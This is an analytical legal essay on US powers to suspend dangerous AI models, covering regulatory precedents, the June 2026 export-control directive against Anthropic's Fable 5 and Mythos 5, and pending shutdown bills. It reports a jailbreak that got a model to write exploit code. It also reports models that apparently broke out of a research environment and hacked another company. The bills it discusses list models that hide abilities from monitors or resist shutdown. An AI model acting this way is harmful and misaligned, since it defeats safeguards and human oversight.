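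The government has also avoided having to use the power. During the war in Afghanistan in 2001, it bought exclusive rights to one company's pictures of the area, which kept them off the market and earned the company money. A government could do the same with a dangerous AI model by paying for exclusive use while the developer repaired it. This would not require a finding of danger, but it would reward the developer for having built something dangerous, and the developer would have to agree to sell.

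### When the emergency calls for permission

Emergency law can also allow the use of a product that has no licence. Section 564 of the food and drug law allows the FDA to authorise an unapproved medicine or vaccine after the Health Secretary has declared that the circumstances justify it. The disease or other threat must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The FDA must reasonably believe that the product may work and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. This standard is much lower than the one for ordinary approval.

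The first Covid-19 vaccine in the United States reached the public under an emergency use authorisation in December 2020 and received full approval the next August. The FDA can also revoke these authorisations. It authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some Covid-19 patients in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation in June because the evidence no longer supported it.

The Atomic Energy Act also has an override that allows a plant to keep running after the NRC has revoked its licence. Congress saw that shutting a plant down can also endanger people, so section 188 lets the NRC take possession of the plant and operate it if the public needs it, with compensation for its use.

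Either approach could keep Ardley's model available to the firms repairing software. An authorisation should have conditions and an end date, because an emergency permission without them could become a way round the licensing law. Courts may be less able to help, since Congress left decisions under section 564 to the agency's discretion.

### What carries over to AI

Mark and Scher use the FAA, the FDA and the NRC as models for approving AI, but worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for the technology. This concern applies mainly to writing rules and granting approvals. The FAA and NRC can both issue an order that takes effect the same day, because Congress gave them that power in advance.

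**Graded restrictions** carry over well to AI. The FAA grounded one type of plane but still allowed test flights, and the NRC can change a licence without suspending it. An AI regulator could likewise disable one capability, limit access to vetted users, or withdraw one model. The statute should include these options, because a regulator that can only order a full shutdown may hesitate to do so, or may order one when a narrower restriction would be enough.

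An AI licensing law should also require prompt review of a suspension order, and the Board's five-day ruling is a better example to follow than the open-ended grounding of the 737 MAX. The reviewer needs the power to lift the order, which the NRC's hearing officer lacks. A reviewer with five days and little expertise could put a dangerous model back online, so the law might let the regulator ask a court to keep the order in force for a few more days.

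The conditions for resumption may be the hardest part to copy. Airlines knew which bearing to replace on the MD-11, and the FAA could check that they had replaced it. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes an AI approval process, based on aircraft certification, that might help. While the developer trained a model, the regulator would list the requirements for releasing it, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the regulator later suspended the licence, it could identify the requirement the model had failed and ask the developer to repeat the experiment for that requirement after fixing the model.

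This depends on good experiments, and Salvador lists the need for reliable tests among the main obstacles to the scheme. Nobody can yet find the dangerous part of a model and replace it as an engineer would replace a faulty bearing, so Ardley might block one way of getting dangerous output from its model and leave many others open. A regulator that demanded proof of complete safety would keep the model offline forever, so it would have to decide in advance how much remaining risk to accept.

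Another difference is that model weights can be copied. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, as Salvador recounts, and more than 100 people had died by the time the agency recovered the remaining 234 gallons. The search was slow, but it could finish because the amount of medicine was fixed. People can keep copying published model weights, so no search could show that every copy was gone.

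The scale of use also differs. MD-11s made up about 9 per cent of UPS's fleet and 4 per cent of FedEx's, according to WTOP News, so both companies could keep delivering parcels. One AI model may serve millions of people and run inside thousands of other companies' products, and a suspension would affect all of them at once. Regulators therefore have reason to plan for substitutes, as Califano did for diabetes patients, and to give important users a short period of restricted access where the danger allows it. But waiting also does more harm when a model is widely used, because every user is exposed to the same flaw.

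Most of these regulators also acted only after people had died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash and the MD-11 after a crash, and patients had died from phenformin. An AI regulator would be trying to act before the first disaster, with only test results as evidence. The nuclear shutdowns of 1979 are a better precedent for that, because the NRC closed the reactors over a calculation error without waiting for an earthquake.

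## What can the United States government do to an AI developer today?

No American agency can shut down a dangerous AI model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. An official who wants to stop one has to rely on a law written for another purpose or on the Constitution. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law, and two of Anthropic's models went offline within hours. The legal basis was weak with respect to ordinary customers, but the same law makes such an order very hard to challenge in court.

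### Where the power has to come from

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman believed a steel shortage would endanger American troops. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against him, holding that his power to give the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave him that power.

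Judges now mostly follow Justice Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labour disputes.

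If the president ordered Ardley to stop serving American customers and cited no statute, his best argument would be that Congress had neither authorized nor forbidden the order. He might have a stronger case if the model itself were attacking the country, since courts accept that a president may respond to a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. But Ardley's model could only help an attacker, which is a very different situation.

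Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it, so citing a statute may not be enough. In 2021 the Supreme Court used this reasoning to end a national ban on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed during the pandemic. The agency had relied on a 1944 law against the spread of disease, which gives examples of measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court did not think Congress had authorized an eviction ban through this law, even though the emergency was real.

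An order against two models from one company is much smaller than a ban that protected millions of tenants. However, if the government claims power over any model that a foreigner can use, that power covers nearly the whole industry. A judge could reasonably consider the full scope of the power as well as its first use.

### Three emergency laws that nearly fit

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

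In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency laws from it. The decision would do little to protect Ardley's foreign business, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to prohibit foreign transactions. It would better protect Ardley's American business. To stop that business, the president might have to argue that Ardley's foreign shareholders have an interest in the model, and judges who would not read tariffs into the word "regulate" are unlikely to accept such an indirect argument for a domestic shutdown.

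IEEPA also forbids the president to restrict the export of "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked orders against the video app TikTok. A model's answers are arguably information too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers IEEPA as an alternative basis for the June 2026 order and finds it even weaker than export law. The essay notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, so the Act can cover remote access to a computer. But the emergency that presidents have declared over communications technology concerns products entering the United States from foreign adversaries, not American exports.

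**Defence production.** The *Defense Production Act* of 1950 mainly lets the president make companies produce things. He can require a company to put the government's orders first and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government could probably use the Act to make Ardley help repair vulnerable software before serving its other customers. It might also try to allocate a data centre's computing power to somebody else, which would stop the model indirectly. But the Act lets the president control the general civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence, and a judge would probably notice that the real purpose was to turn off the model. President Biden's 2023 order used the Act's information-gathering powers to require developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

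**Communications.** The law that reads most like an off switch is section 706 of the *Communications Act* of 1934. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he can close any "facility or station for wire communication", whether or not its owner has broken a rule. For radio stations, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. Since a data centre sends its answers over cables, the president could claim that it is a facility for wire communication. But Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph networks, and running a model is very different from carrying messages. It would also be difficult to proclaim a threat of war because an unknown criminal might misuse Ardley's model, and closing the data centre would cut off its other tenants.

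### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. According to the Center for American Progress, the model's ability to find flaws in software prompted the voluntary testing programme that President Trump ordered on 2 June. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, which was for government bodies and selected companies.

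The trouble began with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his account as the government's version of events.

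At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models online.

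The directive restricted two products and did not suspend a licence, but in practice it stopped an activity that had not required a licence earlier that day. Anthropic could apply for licences through the department's usual online system. The requirement had no end date and would last until the department sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

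More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington. Three days later Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence and let Anthropic's foreign staff work on it again, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

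Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards itself and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on standards for releasing this model and future ones. It began restoring Fable 5 to customers on 1 July (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

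The department reserved the right to bring the requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The second condition is a breach-based ground, and the first is close to a harm-based one. Neither helps a company much in planning ahead, because the detailed terms of the commitments are not public and almost anything could count as a change of circumstances.

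### Was it an export?

The legal basis for the letter is the *Export Control Reform Act* of 2018. Earlier export-control statutes expired from time to time, but this one has no end date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* explains. The Act requires the Commerce Department to have a way to tell companies, "individually by specific notice", that they need a licence for an export. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect without public consultation, and normally only the recipient knows its contents.

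The department had often used these letters before. They usually stop an American firm from selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A public rule often follows. The June letter was new in its breadth, covering every foreign person in the world.

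Lutnick's letter relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, about emerging technologies, and on section 744.22(b) of the department's export regulations, about foreign military intelligence. To apply either to an ordinary foreign customer, the department would have to establish three things:

1. A model is an item that export law covers.
2. Either officials had properly identified it as an emerging technology essential to national security, or there was an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of it.
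3. A company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it over the internet.

The last of these is probably the hardest. The Act, in U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), defines an export to include sending an item out of the country and releasing "technology or source code" to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Emailing a model's weights to Canada would easily fit this definition, and letting a foreign engineer work with the weights in California might too. But a customer who types a question receives only an answer from Anthropic's servers, never the weights.

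The department had told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that this kind of access was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. When the department revised its rules in 2016, it explained that merely having "potential access" to technology does not count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and the bill was still pending in June. In *Youngstown*, Truman's case was weakened because Congress had considered granting the power he claimed and refused. A pending bill is weaker evidence than a refusal, but it suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked the power to control remote access.

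One of the department's two possible answers concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If someone can copy much of a model by questioning it, giving them access is a little like giving them the technology. The Harvard essay replies that a skilled programmer can similarly work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs.

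Rozenshtein suggests the other answer, that each dangerous reply might itself be an export. The rules define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This seems the better argument, because the user does receive the reply. But it would justify controlling dangerous replies, while Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves. To defend the wider order, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban would prevent the export of dangerous replies.

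The way the department chose its target also raises problems. Section 4817 allows controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which describes a process involving several departments and a public comment period. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other departments and that none was needed. He may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but section 4817 lets the department use such a letter as an interim control on a technology that has already been through the process. The government's best reply is probably that the department asked for public comment on possible emerging technologies in 2018 and included AI on the list, though that is a weak basis for controlling two particular models eight years later.

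The rule on military intelligence has a different weakness, which is that it applies to listed countries such as China and Russia and so would not cover a Canadian paralegal. The government could answer that a company that cannot identify its foreign users cannot keep spies out, so any account might be a front. This is a fair point about Anthropic, but it applies equally to nearly every other company that sells software online.

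One of the Act's stated purposes is to control items that people could use to disrupt critical infrastructure, and a model that finds and exploits software flaws fits that description well. Section 4813(d) goes further for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks. It requires Americans to get a licence for activities that may support making those weapons, even if the items involved are not otherwise controlled. So if Ardley's model helped people make a biological weapon, the department could argue that it did not need to prove an export.

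Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, wrote that the June letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, Anthropic did not have to cut off its customers, but few companies would take that risk. A person who wilfully breaks the Act can go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company can face a fine of $1 million for a criminal offence. The civil penalty for each violation can be $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

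The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for keeping the weights from foreigners than for cutting off ordinary users. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter arrived, before the letter's text was public. The published text weakened the government's case because it showed that officials had relied on a rule about a few countries to justify a worldwide restriction.

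### How much can a court do about it?

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company ask a federal court to set aside an order like this one. But section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's export-control functions from most of that law, including the sections on judicial review and public rulemaking. The exemption also covers section 558, so even a company that holds an export licence cannot rely on the usual right to notice and a chance to comply before a suspension. The Export Control Reform Act expressly lets the department suspend or revoke export licences, and the provision that grants this power lists no grounds for using it.

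Courts can still hear a claim that an order violates the Constitution, and Anthropic could have argued that it was owed a prompt hearing after losing the use of its own product. The department offered a form for licence applications, but this did not give the company a chance to dispute the danger. A company also gets a hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty, but it would first have to disobey the order and risk that penalty.

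A court can also stop an official who acts entirely outside the powers that Congress granted. Lawyers call this *ultra vires* review, and it is very narrow. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the Commerce Department had put a Chinese clothing company on a trade blacklist over allegations of forced labour, and the company argued that the Act did not permit blacklisting for that reason. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. It held that the company had to show that the department had plainly broken a clear and specific prohibition, and that a reasonable reading of the Act was not enough.

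Most of the arguments against the June directive would be hard to sustain under that narrow test. The department has a weak but not absurd case that access is an export. A judge conducting ordinary review could reject that case by choosing the better reading, but the government can win under the narrow test even if its reading is the worse one.

The most promising argument may be that the law protects informational materials. Congress copied this protection from IEEPA into the 2018 Act, although the Harvard essay describes it as a limit that applies to IEEPA and not to export controls. Under section 4817, the Secretary "may not control" technology that the IEEPA exemption covers, as the text on FindLaw shows, and section 4813 applies the same limit to the rest of the department's export powers. This is the kind of specific prohibition the appeals court asked for. Legion raised the point in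 its complaint, but it would still have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is more like a newspaper than a tool. The exemption also excludes some exports that the government controls on security grounds.

Legion was an awkward plaintiff. It was a customer with some employees in Canada, it had built its product on Fable 5, and it wanted the court to cancel an order addressed to someone else. Anthropic was the obvious plaintiff but chose to negotiate. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, which removed most of what Legion was asking for. Courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide, but the government has to show that it is not likely to repeat the conduct, and here it had expressly kept that option open.

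The main practical lesson of the case for developers may be that an order can do most of its damage in two or three weeks, and that the government can withdraw it before a judge rules. If it does, the next developer to get a letter will know no more about its rights than Anthropic did.

### Did the danger justify it?

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had caused the order, and said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks.

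Those reasons do not fully fit the law the department used. If the worry was that attackers would reach American computers before anyone had repaired them, it made no difference whether the attackers were foreign. Transformer argues that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew a ban on foreign users would achieve this. That would explain why officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release altogether. The case also shows why a regulator needs a proper harm-based power, because an official without one has to pretend the problem is something else.

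Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the alleged danger. The company said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said outside testers and the government had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a method that unlocked the model's abilities in general. It doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak, and warned that applying the same standard elsewhere would stop almost all new releases.

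If the point about other models is true, taking Fable 5 offline would have protected nobody, since an attacker could have used a competitor's model that evening. The main evidence for it is Anthropic's own tests, though the many security experts who called the threat overstated give it some support. The government might reply that the demonstration was only a sample, and that a method that exposes minor flaws today could expose serious ones tomorrow. Neither side could prove its case to the public without publishing the technique. An independent laboratory could have repeated the test on Fable 5 and three or four rivals over a weekend, and the result would have been better evidence than either side's assurances.

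Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought the company had to accept some responsibility for the outcome, since it had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI dangers seriously. That is a little unfair, because asking the government to act on those dangers is not asking it to act without rules. But Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and two months later it was selling a version of the same model with safeguards it admitted were imperfect.

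Critics who want more regulation and critics who want less both disliked the order. Transformer, which favours government oversight of dangerous models, called it "the worst version" of a licensing regime because there was no formal testing and no agreed threshold. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues from a free-market position that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a crate with a serial number. This is a good objection to controlling published weights, but it is less convincing about Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off and did switch off by midnight.

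Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more enforcement money. Several observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

### Is this licensing in disguise?

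The June executive order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework for developers of those models in early August but did not publish it. Several senators have written to ask what it contains.

The case for calling this "de facto licensing" rests on what companies and officials did from late June, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary programme. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider release. Later that month, according to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers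 now knew his bureau could restrict their models if they ignored the executive order's process.

| | An ordinary licence | The federal arrangement for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Release without permission | Unlawful | Lawful, unless the Commerce Department sends an order |
| Who has to take part | Anyone the statute covers | Nobody in law, though officials may press the largest developers |
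| Standard for approval | In published rules | Unpublished |
| After a refusal | A formal decision, which the applicant can usually appeal | A request to wait, with no clear route of appeal |
| How permission ends | Suspension or revocation under the statute | A new letter, or a telephone call |

The phrase fairly describes the pressure on the biggest American developers. Once one company has lost its best product for 18 days, its competitors will find it difficult to refuse a request from the same officials. But the evidence comes from two companies over one summer, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to help design the permanent system. The evidence would be stronger if the government had punished a developer for releasing a covered model without offering it for testing. Anthropic's case doesn't quite fit, because the company had worked with the government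 on testing Fable 5 before the launch and got into trouble over a flaw that someone found afterwards.

The term "de facto licensing" also overstates OpenAI's legal protection, because the go-ahead it received gave it none of a licence holder's rights. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration could secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that it has done so, but no published rule would prevent it.

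The arrangement is weakest against developers with little to lose from an American order. It works on companies that run their models on their own servers, sell to foreigners and want good relations with Washington. A letter would achieve much less against a developer that had already published its model's weights.

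## What emergency orders would the bills before Congress allow?

The June 2026 directive had no published standard, no hearing and no end date. Two bills that House members introduced on 23 July would give officials a statutory power to stop a dangerous AI model. A draft that Anthropic was showing lawmakers in October would instead let the government ask a judge to stop such a model. None of the three would create a licence for developers. Orders under them would stop or restrict activities that need no licence, usually one model at a time, and a developer could lose the use of its model without having broken any rule.

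Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) contains the most detailed of these powers. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would cover Ardley even if Ardley were too small to need an audit.

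### What is an imminent catastrophic risk?

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute materially to the harm in one of these ways:

- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
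- by carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or a user.

The harm must come from a "single incident", so a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would fall below the threshold, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. "Property" includes intangible property but not a fall in a company's share price, and the bill doesn't mention lost income. A cyberattack that closed a port for a fortnight might cost far more than $1 billion in lost trade without doing $1 billion of damage to property.

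The bill uses "imminent" less strictly than the word suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". So the risk has to exist now, but the disaster can be some way off. This standard is much closer to the FDA's idea of an imminent hazard than to the 2016 definition that made it so hard to suspend drug wholesalers.

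The bill also doesn't specify how likely the disaster must be. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to calculate it, and a developer could argue that 1 per cent is not material. The Secretary could reduce the uncertainty by publishing methods for assessing these risks. If relevant methods exist, the Secretary must apply them to the model before making the finding needed for a longer order.

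Ardley's model finds unknown software flaws and writes code to exploit them, which probably counts as help with a cyber weapon. The argument would be about how much harm an attack could do. One attack could plausibly injure more than 50 people if the flaws are in software that runs hospitals or power stations, but the Secretary would struggle to justify an order if they are in a photo editor.

In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that other public models could find the same flaws. It isn't clear whether that defence would work under section 8. The weapons route covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anyone can get the same help from three competing chatbots. But a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information does not count what other foundation models (general-purpose models) can produce. The government would argue that Congress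 did not want one developer's release to excuse another's. That is probably the better reading, since otherwise each dangerous release would make the next one harder to stop. Still, the Secretary would protect nobody by shutting down one model while its competitors kept offering the same help.

### How long could an order last?

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and, promptly after issuing the order, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

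The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can apply to particular users, uses or means of access, or only while a named safeguard is missing. The Secretary could therefore block Ardley's ordinary customers from using the model while letting the firms repairing software keep using it. The order must state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the risk.

Suppose the Secretary serves an order on Ardley and both sides use all the time they have.

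| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Ardley asks for a hearing, on the last day it can |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order replaces it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

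A provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. In this example that would be day 47, so the 45-day limit comes first. If Ardley asked for the hearing on day 0, the decision would be due by day 30 and the order would lapse by day 37, eight days before that limit. A final order is valid only if the provisional order is still in force when the Secretary issues it, so in the first case a cautious Secretary would probably sign the final order on day 44.

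The Secretary gains nothing by ignoring a request for a hearing. There can be no final order without a decision on the request, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

A final order requires a full written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on the current facts. The number of renewals is unlimited, so a model could stay offline for years.

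The Secretary must publish final orders, redacted where necessary, but need not publish provisional ones. A model could therefore be unavailable for six weeks without any official public explanation. Congress, however, would receive the order and its preliminary basis within three days. In June, several lawmakers were still waiting for a formal briefing days after the directive, according to Simple News Channel's *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026).

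At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define the phrase, but a court might well adopt the meaning used by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hearing officers, which requires more than suspicion but not proof that a claim is probably true.

The hearing's main weakness is that the Secretary decides the result. A hearing officer may conduct it, but the Secretary picks the officer. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before making the main decisions but can ignore the advice. An American pilot can appeal an emergency suspension to a separate agency, whereas Ardley would have to ask the Secretary, who signed the order, to reverse it.

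Ardley might do better to ask the Secretary to rescind the order, since the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must rescind the order if the developer has met its stated conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. If Ardley finished its fix on day 21 and applied that day, it would have an answer by day 35, before the deadline for the hearing decision.

Disobeying an emergency order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer break it, such as a cloud company that keeps the model running, and would normally cover modified versions of the model.

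### When could a judge step in?

No court could review or pause a provisional order on ordinary grounds until the Secretary had issued a final one. On the timetable above, Ardley could not argue that its order was arbitrary or unlawful until day 45, after more than six weeks offline.

The process should move faster from then on. The federal district court in Washington would have exclusive jurisdiction and would have to set a schedule within ten days of the developer filing its case. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge paused it. Either side could appeal within 30 days of the judgment.

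The bill's biggest flaw is probably that a Secretary could keep a model offline for 45 days, then let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, and so avoid having to defend the evidence in ordinary court review. The June directive similarly ended before a court could rule on it.

A company can bring constitutional claims immediately, so Ardley could ask a court on day 0 to rule that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It might argue that 40 days is too long to wait for a hearing decision, citing the horse trainer whose hearing could have come too late. The government would cite the suspended banker's 90-day timetable. A court would probably uphold the 40-day timetable as a general rule, but it would be harder to defend against a company that needed only three weeks to fix its model.

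A claim that section 8 is valid but a particular order is unconstitutional fits the bill's wording less well. Judges would probably still find a way to hear it, because they are usually reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims completely.

### Would section 8 have prevented the June directive?

The bill would make section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order that avoided this procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it directly in the Washington court, even though export law normally blocks such challenges. A president who went ahead anyway would be acting against the wishes of Congress, as Truman did in the steel case.

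Anthropic would still have had to show that the clause covered the June directive. The directive certainly had the effect of restricting deployment, but the clause covers only actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's letter relied on rules about emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. The government would have argued that its concern was espionage and that nobody had mentioned 50 deaths or $1 billion.

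Anthropic could have replied by citing officials' statements about a cyber weapon and the government's unready defences. Those statements suggest that officials feared serious cyberattacks, and a judge could have treated that fear as the real reason for the letter. But officials never estimated how large an attack they feared. The clause probably would not have barred the directive, but it would have given Anthropic a reasonable case and a court to bring it in.

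The limited clause also creates a bad incentive. An official who believes a model could kill thousands must follow section 8, which requires written reasons, deadlines and a hearing, while an official with a smaller worry can still send an export-control letter with none of these. Congress could fix this by extending the clause to any order that takes a model offline because of what the model can do. It would be difficult to do so without weakening ordinary export controls, such as a ban on sending a model's weights to a foreign army.

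### The Homeland Security version

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Lieu also cited the White House's recent restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

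The Secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had already occurred. That means one of these events, outside structured testing:

- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
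- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The first, third and fourth events can happen without hurting anybody. The fourth is very broad, because a customer-service bot that learned to keep people talking might be pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

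Under this approach, Homeland Security could not act in Ardley's case, because there has been no incident. Ardley's model has followed the instructions of everyone who used it, and nobody has been hurt. The danger is that it will also follow a criminal's instructions. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow an order on the same facts if the possible attack were large enough.

The Hugging Face hack might not qualify either. OpenAI could say that it happened during a structured test. The government would reply that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment and attacked another company's computers, which seems right. But the bill applies only to companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and OpenAI could argue that it did not yet offer these models to anyone because they were still in testing. Homeland Security could fix this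 by rule, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by covering internal use directly.

The Kill Switch Act would not require notice before an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, after which silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within the first 60 days. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

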